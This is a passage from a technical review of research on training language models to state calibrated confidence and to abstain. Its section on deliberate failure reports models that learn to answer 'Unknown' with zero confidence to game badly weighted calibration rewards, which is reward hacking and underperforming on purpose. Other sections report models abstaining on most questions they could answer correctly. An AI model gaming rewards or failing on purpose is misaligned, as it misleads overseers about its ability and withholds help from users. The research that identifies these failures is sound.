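Their proof of this conflict has a gap. It counts how a change in the model's responses affects average confidence, but not how the same change affects accuracy, although higher accuracy also narrows the gap between the two. If calibration error is the squared gap between average confidence $C$ and accuracy $A$, including both effects makes the overlap between the two training directions proportional to

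$$(C-A)\,A(1-A)\,\big[1-(\bar c_{\text{right}}-\bar c_{\text{wrong}})\big]$$

where $\bar c_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar c_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average confidence in right and wrong responses. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so this is never negative for an overconfident model, and the conflict disappears.

Under RLCR, a right answer with stated confidence $c$ earns $2c$ more reward than a wrong answer with the same confidence. The difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%, whereas with a plain correctness reward it is always 1. RLCR may therefore give a model a weaker incentive to improve on problems it rarely solves, although GRPO partly offsets this by rescaling the rewards within each question.

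Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), splits each response into two parts. The reasoning and answer tokens receive only the correctness signal, and the confidence tokens receive only the calibration signal. As in Rewarding Doubt, stating low confidence can't reinforce a wrong answer. The same weights produce both parts, so training on one may still affect the other.

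The target for the confidence statement combines whether the answer was right with the share of right answers among the eight replies sampled for the question. The share is less noisy but does not distinguish right replies from wrong ones. The penalty is the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target, which is not a proper scoring rule. For example, if the two parts have equal weight and 60% of the replies are right, a model that cannot distinguish right replies from wrong ones minimizes its expected penalty by stating 80% confidence.

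The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with each method and averaged the results over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no stated confidence | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

*The first row uses token probabilities as confidence.*

DCPO was 4.3 percentage points more accurate than RLCR and slightly better calibrated. It is less clear that the Brier term made RLCR less accurate. Just having the GRPO model state its confidence lowered its accuracy by 3 points, and RLCR was only 0.9 points less accurate than this version of the GRPO model. RLCR was more accurate than it on three of the five sets. RLCR did worse only on two years of AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year, scoring 32.8% against 40.0% on one and 24.1% against 28.3% on the other. This pattern is consistent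 with a weaker incentive on hard problems, but with so few problems it could also be due to chance.

RLCR also lost accuracy on programming tasks, averaging 48% against 51% for both GRPO and DCPO. Separating the signals seems a sensible precaution, and it did not reduce accuracy in these tests, but there is little evidence that combined rewards seriously harm accuracy.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

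Before attempting a problem, a reasoning model can estimate its chance of solving it. Afterwards, it can estimate the chance that its solution is correct. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) had models state both confidence estimates and trained each estimate on a different target.

The target for the number given before reasoning is the share of right answers among all the replies sampled for the question, while the target for the number given after reasoning is whether that particular answer is right. Each number earns a squared-error reward, in addition to the reward for correctness. Finlay and colleagues had to train the first number alone for a while because all replies to a question share its target, so its reward varied little among those replies and the other rewards outweighed it.

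They compared this with simplified versions of other methods on 1,000 mathematics problems, using models of 7 and 30 billion parameters.

| Training | 7B: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | 30B: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0.211 | 0.502 | 78.9% | 0.162 | 0.528 | 83.3% |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 | 82.6% |
| Confidence before reasoning only | 0.070 | 0.681 | 80.1% | 0.023 | 0.508 | 82.8% |
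| DCPO, without separate signals | 0.059 | 0.780 | 78.9% | 0.027 | 0.811 | 81.7% |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 78.0% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 81.7% |

*CALIBER's results use the confidence stated after reasoning.*

The 30-billion-parameter model that stated confidence only before reasoning is another example like successor A from the first section. Its ECE is nearly the lowest in the table, but its AUROC is close to chance. Its Brier score of 0.143 is almost exactly the score it would have got by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence.

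CALIBER clearly helped the smaller model. In the larger model, the differences in ECE between CALIBER and both RLCR and DCPO are too small to mean much, particularly since Finlay and colleagues used the same 1,000 problems to choose which checkpoint of each model to report. RLCR also had a better Brier score than CALIBER in the larger model (0.110 against 0.115).

In the larger model, CALIBER's advantage appears on unfamiliar questions. Its ECE was 0.025 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 0.130 for RLCR, and 0.111 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.144. RLCR's accuracy on GPQA was also only 43%, compared with 60% for RLVR and 58% for CALIBER. Finlay and colleagues do not explain this drop, which is much larger than any that Damani and colleagues reported.

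The researchers swapped the targets to test whether the choice mattered. On the mathematics problems, the smaller model was about as well calibrated with the swapped targets as with the original ones. On all three unfamiliar sets, swapping raised ECE in both models. The smaller model's ECE on TriviaQA, for example, rose from 0.082 to 0.128.

Reasoning changed the model's stated confidence only modestly. On unfamiliar questions, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5 percentage points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

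### When answering wrongly pays

Che and colleagues' example showed that the Brier score alone can reward a model for becoming less accurate, so a reward for correctness has to outweigh it. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out when the correctness reward does outweigh it.

Suppose a developer wants to punish confident errors more and multiplies the Brier term by $k$. The reward is then $y-k(y-c)^2$, and a calibrated model with a chance $c$ of being right expects

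$$c-kc(1-c)$$

At $c=0.3$, this is 0.09 for $k=1$ but −0.12 for $k=2$. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0 in both cases, so the model scores higher by giving one when $k=2$.

The table gives a calibrated model's expected reward for several chances of being right. In the last column, the logarithmic score replaces the Brier term added to the correctness reward.

| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Brier term, k = 1 | Brier term, k = 2 | Logarithmic term |
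|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Failing deliberately scores higher than trying wherever the number is negative. With $k=2$, this happens on every question the model has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly. With the logarithmic term, the threshold rises to about 65%.

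A model could also give wrong answers deliberately only some of the time. If its best answer has a 20% chance of being right, but a calibrated model's expected reward is higher at 10%, it can give that answer half the time, give nonsense the other half, and state 10% confidence every time, while remaining perfectly calibrated. A reward therefore avoids encouraging deliberate errors only if a calibrated model's expected reward never falls as its accuracy rises.

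Tan and colleagues turn this into a simple test. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. Under a proper scoring rule, a calibrated model's expected reward changes with its accuracy at the rate $f(c)-g(c)$. As confidence increases, $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises, so this difference is smallest at the lowest confidence. The reward is safe exactly when

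$$f(0)\ge g(0)$$

In words, a right answer given with zero confidence must earn at least as much reward as a wrong answer given with zero confidence. With the weighted Brier term, $f(0)=1-k$ and $g(0)=0$, so $k$ can be at most 1. RLCR uses this maximum, $k=1$. Che and colleagues' reward for a confidence report also meets the condition, because it gives correctness more weight than the Brier term.

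With a logarithmic term of any weight, a model can gain reward by failing deliberately, because $\ln c$ falls without limit as $c$ approaches 0. Clipping the confidence can prevent this. Tan and colleagues' models could not state a confidence below 1/202, and with a weight of $1/\ln 202\approx0.19$ on the logarithmic term, failing deliberately never increased their reward at any confidence they could state.

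They also prove that every safe proper reward is a weighted average over abstention thresholds, as in Wu and colleagues' derivation, possibly with a fixed bonus for right answers. Choosing a reward for stated confidence therefore amounts to deciding how much weight to give each threshold.

### Deliberate failure in trained models

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with these rewards on four sets of questions. They used a version of GRPO without the normalisation step, which could have distorted the rewards. HotpotQA-Modified is their variant of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random, so a question's difficulty depends on how many of the removed paragraphs were relevant.

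| Questions | Correctness only | Brier term, k = 1 | Brier term, k = 2 | Logarithmic term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 6.2% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| BigMath, easy | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 93.9% |
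| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 27.5% |
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% |

*Accuracy after training.*

Doubling the Brier term reduced accuracy to almost nothing on DeepMath's mathematics problems. On HotpotQA-Modified, the model trained with the doubled term gave 16% fewer right answers on easy questions, 45% fewer on medium ones and 54% fewer on hard ones than the model trained for correctness alone. Training on the Brier or logarithmic score with no correctness reward reduced accuracy to nearly zero on all four datasets. Some models ended up replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

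A model that always replies "Unknown" with 0% confidence makes no confident errors and has a perfect ECE and Brier score, so only its low accuracy reveals the failure. If a model fails this way only on hard questions, even its overall accuracy could rise during training, because gains on easy questions could outweigh the losses on hard ones.

An unsafe reward did not always cause failure. With $k=2$, the model kept its accuracy on BigMath and on the original HotpotQA. This makes sense on HotpotQA, because the model could answer about 65% of the questions, so honest answers earned more on average than giving up. Its persistence on the hard BigMath problems is harder to explain, because it solved only a third of them. Tan and colleagues leave open what determines whether a model discovers the strategy of giving up.

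### Punishing overconfidence more than underconfidence

All safe proper rewards favour the true probability, but they charge different amounts for missing it. Under RLCR's reward, stating $c$ when the true chance is $p$ costs $(c-p)^2$, the same in both directions. Tan and colleagues constructed a spectrum of safe rewards on either side of this one. At one end is the plain correctness reward, which charges nothing for any misstatement. At the other is a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores:

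$$f(c)=c,\qquad g(c)=c+\ln(1-c)$$

A wrong answer stated with 99% confidence loses 3.6 points under the hybrid and 0.98 under RLCR's reward. The hybrid averages the original penalties, $t/(1-t)$, over all thresholds without Wu and colleagues' rescaling, so high thresholds count for much more because their penalties are so large.

The next table shows the average penalty for stating 90% or 50% when the true chance is 70%. The values follow from Tan and colleagues' formulas, in which a parameter sets how lenient or harsh the intermediate rewards are.

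| Reward | Cost of stating 90% | Cost of stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Very lenient (Overconfidence-1000) | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Lenient (Overconfidence-4) | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR's reward | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Harsh (Underconfidence-4) | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Harshest (Brier-log hybrid) | 0.130 | 0.047 |

A model that found the exact best strategy would be calibrated under all of these rewards except the first. Real models make mistakes, and the reward determines which mistakes are penalized less. As expected, rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence, the very lenient reward produced slightly less, and overconfidence generally kept falling as the rewards became harsher. This trend appeared in Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many replies had an invalid format.

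The harshest reward, the hybrid, also reduced accuracy, which the safety test does not predict. On DeepMath's easy questions, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy was 33% with the hybrid, compared with 53% with correctness alone. It was 23% compared with 39% on medium questions, and 29% compared with 42% on hard ones. On the other three sets, the hybrid reduced accuracy by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

One possible reason is that the safety test assumes a calibrated model, while models usually begin training overconfident. If a model has a 50% chance of being right but states 95% confidence, its expected score is 0.05 points under RLCR's reward and −0.55 under the hybrid. Replying "Unknown" with 0% confidence scores 0 under both. Until the model learns to lower its confidence, replying "Unknown" therefore scores better under the hybrid than attempting an answer. Even a calibrated model gains little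 from attempting a hard question. With a 30% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.05 points under the hybrid, 0.09 under RLCR's reward and 0.30 under correctness alone. Unstable training could also have caused the drop.

RLCR's reward already penalises high-confidence errors more than low-confidence ones, since a wrong answer loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence and 0.09 at 30%. Widening that gap does not change which confidence is best to state. It can make an imperfect model more cautious, but it also makes hard questions less worth attempting. On BigMath, Tan and colleagues found that RLCR's reward and the hybrid both produced well-calibrated models, so the extra harshness had little visible benefit there. A moderately harsh reward (Underconfidence-1) kept accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions at 52%. If a developer's model is still overconfident after training with RLCR, that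 reward is a safer choice than the hybrid and much safer than doubling the Brier term.

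## Whether stated confidence and token probabilities move together

RLCR and CALIBER (Finlay and colleagues) train the confidence a model writes after its answer, while Bounded DPO and calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) change the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Fixing one kind of confidence may not help people who rely on the other.

### Which kind of confidence is more reliable

In 2023, stated confidence seemed to avoid the damage that RLHF does to token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked five RLHF models for an answer and the probability that it was correct. Token probabilities were unavailable for several of these models, so the researchers estimated them by sampling ten answers and taking the share of the most common one.

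| Model | ECE on TriviaQA: sampled / stated | ECE on SciQ: sampled / stated / stated with four guesses | Ranking on TriviaQA: sampled / stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 / 0.068 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.869 / 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.950 / 0.937 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 | 0.216 / 0.265 / 0.151 | 0.915 / 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.882 / 0.903 |
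| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.865 / 0.793 |

*The last column is the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage. Higher is better.*

On TriviaQA, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in all five models. On SciQ, it was clearly better calibrated only when the model had to list four guesses with a probability for each. The advantage of stated confidence was mainly that it was closer to the models' actual accuracy. It was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones in only two of the five models on TriviaQA.

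Later comparisons disagree. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, cite one study that favoured token probabilities for less common questions and another that favoured agreement among samples over stated confidence. Their own experiments suggest one reason for the disagreement. For five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they fixed each answer and its stated confidence, then computed the answer's token-level confidence after different prompts.

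| Confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token-level, after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token-level, after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

*Averages over 20 combinations of model and question set.*

On average, stated confidence was worse calibrated than token-level confidence, unlike in 2023. Which of the two better separated correct from incorrect answers depended on the prompt, even though the answers were identical. Token-level confidence had nearly the same ECE under both prompts, but its average was too low after the bare question (0.15) and too high after the other prompt (0.73). Comparisons of token probabilities before and after training therefore have to use the same prompt.

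In larger models that answer without reasoning, token probabilities distinguish correct from incorrect answers better than stated confidence does. Kumaran (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B on multiple-choice questions in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. The probability of the chosen option had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. In reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. This fits Moon's finding that the final answer's token probabilities carry little information about correctness once a model has reasoned its way to that answer.

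### Confidence as readiness to commit

Kumaran mainly asked what stated confidence measures, if it predicts correctness so poorly. In the experiment, the model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing that another decision would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose either to abstain or to commit, which meant showing the answer to a fictitious user.

Stated confidence predicted this choice much better than it predicted correctness. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format, its AUROC averaged 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. For token-level confidence in the four non-reasoning models, the average difference was 0.015. The difference for stated confidence was about as large in four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.

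If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 50%, its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, however well or badly it predicts correctness. A gap between how well confidence predicts the two therefore proves little by itself, so Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token-level confidence could account for and tested the remainder. In the non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but no longer predicted correctness (0.49). In the reverse test, the part of token-level confidence that stated confidence could not account for predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

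Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects a readiness to commit. The part that doesn't track correctness could also be a mistaken estimate of correctness. A model that systematically overrates its chemistry answers would state high confidence in them and stand by them whether or not they were right. Under either explanation, part of stated confidence guides behaviour without tracking correctness.

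The internal activity of Gemma 4 shows a similar split. Just after the answer, and before any mention of abstaining, a linear probe predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94. Another probe predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of only 0.66. Kumaran also tested causation by *steering*, which means adding a chosen vector to the network's activity. The vector was the difference in activity between answers with high and low stated confidence, minus any component it shared with the corresponding vector for token-level confidence. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, and steering towards high confidence had a smaller opposite effect. Steering with the component specific to token-level confidence also changed how often the model abstained, so both kinds of confidence seem to influence the decision. The test covered 200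 questions and one model.

These results suggest that training on stated confidence could make a model less ready to commit in general, so that it states lower numbers and abstains more often without getting better at recognising its errors. LACIE's models, for example, declined more questions although no training example taught them to. Rewarding Doubt, however, made stated confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which a general change in readiness could not have done. Kumaran trained no models and leaves open which stage of training produces the split.

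### The same answer from the model and from a user

Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed each of the four options of a multiple-choice question, one at a time, in either the model's own earlier reply or the user's message. They then asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct.

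| Confidence measure | Extra confidence, six open models | Extra ECE, six open models | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.098 | 0.076 |
| Stated percentage | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.112 |
| Stated in words | 0.268 | 0.261 | 0.222 |

*Each value is the result for the model's own reply minus the result for the user's message.*

The size of the effect varied widely across the open models, which had 4 to 70 billion parameters. The stated percentage rose by 35 points in Qwen3 30B but by less than 2 in Llama 3.1 70B. The wording of the percentage prompts also differed ("your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other), so the speaker's role may not explain the whole difference.

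Other superficial features also affect stated confidence. When Kim and Kang replaced one accepted form of a correct trivia answer with the dataset's standard form, stated confidence rose by 0.114 on average. That is about twice the 0.056 difference in confidence between a correct answer and another model's wrong answer to the same question. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that approving, critical and even irrelevant remarks in the prompt raised stated confidence and weakened its link to the model's internal probabilities.

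Training could improve calibration just by offsetting the extra confidence that models give their own replies. The model would learn to state lower confidence after its own answers, which would reduce ECE, but it would be no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Researchers could test for this by putting the same answers in a user's message and asking the trained model to rate them. If the model had become better at judging answers, AUROC should improve there too. No study appears to have run this test.

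### Hedging words and sampled answers

Hedging words can be compared with how much a model's answers vary when it answers the same question repeatedly. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, call a hedge faithful if it matches this variation. For a short answer, they compute

$$\text{faithfulness}=1-|d-s|$$

where $s$ is the share of 20 sampled answers that do not contradict the answer, and $d$ is how certain the answer sounds, both on a scale from 0 to 1. They average the score within ten bands of $s$ and then across the bands. A model that never hedges has $d=1$, so it scores about 0.5.

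With an ordinary prompt, three Gemini models and two GPT models scored 0.52 to 0.57 because they gave no hedges. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the best scores to 0.70 for Gemini Ultra and 0.63 for GPT-4. Even then, the hedges were only weakly related to how much the sampled answers varied. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and stated others without hedging even though their sampled answers disagreed.

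Comparing such scores with the usual reference point of 0.5 makes them look better than they are. A model that attached "possible", meaning 50%, to every answer would score $1-0.25=0.75$, even though its hedging would be as uniform as the confidence successor A stated.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to hedge faithfully and then measured whether their answers changed. For each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, they sampled ten answers from the model, measured how often the others contradicted each one, and added a matching phrase, from "impossible" to "certain". They then fine-tuned the model on its own hedged answers, without using the correct answers at any stage.

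On new PopQA questions, faithfulness rose from 0.52 to 0.71 in Tülu 3 8B, from 0.53 to 0.79 in OLMo 2 7B and from 0.52 to 0.78 in OLMo 2 13B. Constant hedging scores 0.75, so the two OLMo models were only slightly above it and Tülu was below it. However, OLMo 2 13B used a wide range of hedges, and they followed the variation in its answers. It would have scored about 0.63 if it had attached the same mix of phrases to its answers at random.

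Eikema and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question from OLMo 2 13B before and after training and grouped them by meaning. The two distributions of answers were very close, and accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points on three question sets. This is the clearest evidence that training can change a model's stated confidence while barely changing its distribution of answers.

That was the aim of the method, but it means that faithful hedging shows uncertainty only where the model's answers vary and cannot correct an error the model makes consistently. A model that answers "Saskatoon" in nearly every sample would learn to call this answer certain, even if it is wrong.

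The hedges can also be awkward for readers. In OLMo 2 13B, 54% of the hedges on PopQA were "impossible" or "almost impossible". When the model says it is "almost impossible" that a certain person directed a film, it gives an answer and rejects it in the same sentence. An abstention would probably be clearer.

Readers may also understand a phrase differently from how the model uses it. Tian and colleagues let models express confidence in phrases such as "likely", then converted each phrase to a probability using either a survey of 123 people or the model's measured accuracy when it chose that phrase. On SciQ, GPT-4's ECE was 0.148 with the survey values and 0.028 with the measured ones. The phrases carried usable information, but people who read them as the survey respondents did would have misjudged how reliable the answers were.

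In controlled experiments, hedges change what people do. Participants in *Relying on the Unreliable* usually checked hedged answers, and Yona and colleagues cite a user study by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which hedges reduced overreliance. There seems to be no such experiment with a model trained for faithful hedging. Hedges from such a model would lead readers to check the answers on which it is inconsistent, which are not always the wrong ones.

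### Training one kind and measuring the other

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues studied ordinary post-training by comparing the stated confidence and token probabilities of six base models with those of their instruct versions on MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

| Model | ECE of option probabilities | ECE of P(True) | ECE of stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 → 0.17 | 0.19 → 0.23 | 0.35 → 0.51 |
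| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.11 | 0.17 → 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.16 → 0.21 | 0.45 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 → 0.14 | 0.13 → 0.19 | 0.40 → 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 → 0.42 | 0.02 → 0.65 | 0.46 → 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.04 → 0.32 | 0.52 → 0.68 |

*Base model → instruct model with its chat template.*

Calibration worsened on all three measures in every model. The two kinds of confidence therefore moved in the same direction, but the sizes of the changes were not closely related. Llama 3.1 70B had the smallest increase in calibration error for option probabilities but one of the larger increases for stated percentages.

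The stated percentages look especially poorly calibrated because the models rated all four options, three of which were wrong. A model that stated 86% for every option would have an ECE of 0.61, the same as the instruct models' average. The test therefore shows that models state high confidence in whatever answer they are given, but it exaggerates how badly calibrated they would be on answers they chose themselves.

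After RLVR, a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can differ widely. In Damani and colleagues' study, the RLVR model's token probabilities helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but its stated confidence did not.

Such differences arise partly because models state only a few distinct numbers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* measures the effective number of confidence levels as $1/\sum_v p_v^2$, where $p_v$ is the share of replies that state the value $v$. A model that states 90% half the time, and 80% and 95% a quarter of the time each, has about 2.7 effective levels. Models trained with GRPO, RLCR and DCPO all had fewer than ten, so many right and wrong answers received the same stated confidence. The paper's method, CREDO, instead reserves two tokens for confidence and uses their relative probability, which can take any value between 0 and 1.

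CREDO's number comes from token probabilities, but not from those of the answer. The same is true of a test by Wang and colleagues. They report that their fine-tuning method, CalibSFT, also improves confidence based on "token probability", with AUROC rising from 0.84 to 0.88 on familiar questions. However, they computed this measure from the probabilities of the digits in the stated confidence, so the test did not measure the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

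Steering experiments show that stated confidence can change almost independently of the answer. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked models only how confident they were that they could answer a question, and had them answer it in a separate run. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stated an average confidence of 88%. Steering moved this average to as low as 11% and as high as 96%, but did not change the separate run that produced the answers.

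Miao and Ungar also found that the internal directions for accuracy and stated confidence were almost at right angles in Qwen2.5-7B. This is weaker evidence that the two are separate, because they measured the directions under different prompts, and even random directions are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. A more useful result is that calibration improved by a factor of 4 to 7 when they estimated accuracy from the network's activity and steered the stated number to match. The network's activity therefore contained information about accuracy that the stated numbers did not reflect.

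Training may use the same information. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training on stated confidence cut ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly to 35.8%. Stating 35.8% confidence for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.230, so the model had learned to do more than lower its confidence across all answers. An analysis of the network suggested that training had mainly changed how its late layers turn an existing signal into stated confidence.

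*Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) uses DPO to train a model's stated confidence to match its token probabilities, without checking whether the answers are correct. The stated confidence can therefore be only as reliable as the token probabilities. If post-training has already pushed those too high, the stated confidence will be too high as well.

No study seems to have fully compared stated confidence and token probabilities before and after training with the methods designed to correct confident errors. The published results for RLCR and CALIBER show how stated confidence changed, and those for bounded DPO and CFT show how token probabilities changed. It is therefore unknown whether RLCR also lowers the token probabilities of a model's wrong answers, or whether a model trained with CFT would tell a user that it is less sure.

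## Whether trained caution follows what the model knows

Caution helps users when it applies to questions the model would get wrong, but a model can also become cautious about questions that merely look hard. These are often the same questions, because most models do badly on obscure subjects. But models also make confident errors on questions that look easy. For example, Qwen3-8B answers "Saskatoon" with near certainty when asked for the capital of Saskatchewan. If training made it cautious only about questions that look hard, it would still give that wrong answer, and it would decline some obscure questions it could have answered correctly.

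### Offering abstention and stating a threshold

Moon has tested most directly whether trained caution follows what the model knows, starting with models that had no special training in abstention. These were 12 checkpoints from the same four open recipes used in Moon's comparison of training stages. They answered short questions from TriviaQA and PopQA under a rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues. The prompt states a threshold and tells the model to abstain if its chance of being right is below it, and an abstention receives credit equal to the threshold.

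The table shows how often the checkpoints abstained on 500 questions under different wordings.

| Prompt | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Question only | 4% |
| Rule with a threshold of 0.75 | 20% |
| Same rule, plus a line offering "I abstain" as a reply | 91% |
| The line offering "I abstain", without any rule | 54% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", without a threshold | 55% |
| Rule at 0.75, stated as points lost for errors | 24% |
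| Rule at 0.75, in two paraphrases | 35% and 10% |
| Rule at 0.75, plus a request for a short reply | 9% |

Adding one line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a stricter threshold should make a model abstain more. Without the line, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points. Four other open models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and the higher threshold raised that by at most 3.4 points, so the first models' lack of room to abstain more above 90% does not explain the result.

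Some decisions also contradicted each other. Without the line, the checkpoints declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40.1% in the worst checkpoint. A model that compares a fixed estimate with the threshold cannot behave this way, though the stated threshold might have shifted the estimate.

Besides having poor self-knowledge, models can fail to act on the probability that an answer is right even when they are told it. In another test, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the checkpoints averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46, but a higher threshold hardly changed how often it abstained on its own answers.

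The models made some use of what they knew. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 0.5, they answered about 7% of the questions. When Moon told them never to abstain, they got 85% of those questions right, compared with 47% of all questions. Picking the same number of questions by P(True) gave 89%, which is not reliably different from 85%. So the models chose well which questions to answer, but they answered far too few, declining about 87% of those they would have got right.

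Applying the threshold outside the model gives better control over how many questions the model answers. Moon took the answers the models gave when told never to abstain, and kept only those whose recalibrated P(True) exceeded the threshold. This left 46% of questions answered at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5, the score was clearly better than that from abstaining on every question. But the method needs labelled questions similar to those the model will be asked. With P(True) recalibrated on TriviaQA and a threshold of 0.75, the models answered 29% of PopQA questions and scored worse than if they had abstained on all of them.

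### Training the decision to abstain

Moon then trained OLMo 3 7B Instruct on 2,276 TriviaQA questions to answer if its recalibrated P(True) exceeded the stated threshold and to say "I don't know" otherwise. Training used thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and a later version added 0.3 and 0.7.

| Stated threshold | Coverage, trained at two thresholds | Coverage, trained at four | Coverage, external threshold |
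|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The model trained at two thresholds answered fewer questions at a threshold of 0.3 than at the stricter 0.5. At 0.75, it withheld 94% to 95% of the correct answers for which its own recalibrated P(True) was above 0.75, and it scored no better than a model that always abstains. Moon suggests that it failed to interpolate between the two training thresholds, since at 0.9 the target was an answer for only 3.3% of questions.

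The trained model's abstention also depended on the wording of the prompt. Asking for a reply of a few words raised its coverage at 0.75 from 1% to at least 93%. The same request raised the original model's coverage from 38% to 97%, so training had made the model more cautious under the familiar prompt but had not made that caution robust. When the prompt expressed the rule as points lost for errors, the trained model answered 32% to 42% of questions and did not become more selective as the penalty rose.

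*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found an even stronger dependence on wording. Half of its training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed this instruction from all the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

Training OLMo 3 at four thresholds worked better. Coverage fell steadily as the threshold rose, and the share of questions with contradictory decisions fell from 14.6% to 0.1%. At 0.4 and 0.6, two thresholds not used in training, the model also scored higher than a policy of always abstaining. It still gained nothing at 0.75, and a request for brevity again raised its coverage to 93%. It also failed a test that Moon had set before the run, because at every threshold not used in training, its decisions matched the external rule for that threshold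 no better than the rule for a neighbouring training threshold. This was a single run with 50% more training examples, so the extra thresholds may not be the only reason for the improvement.

### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

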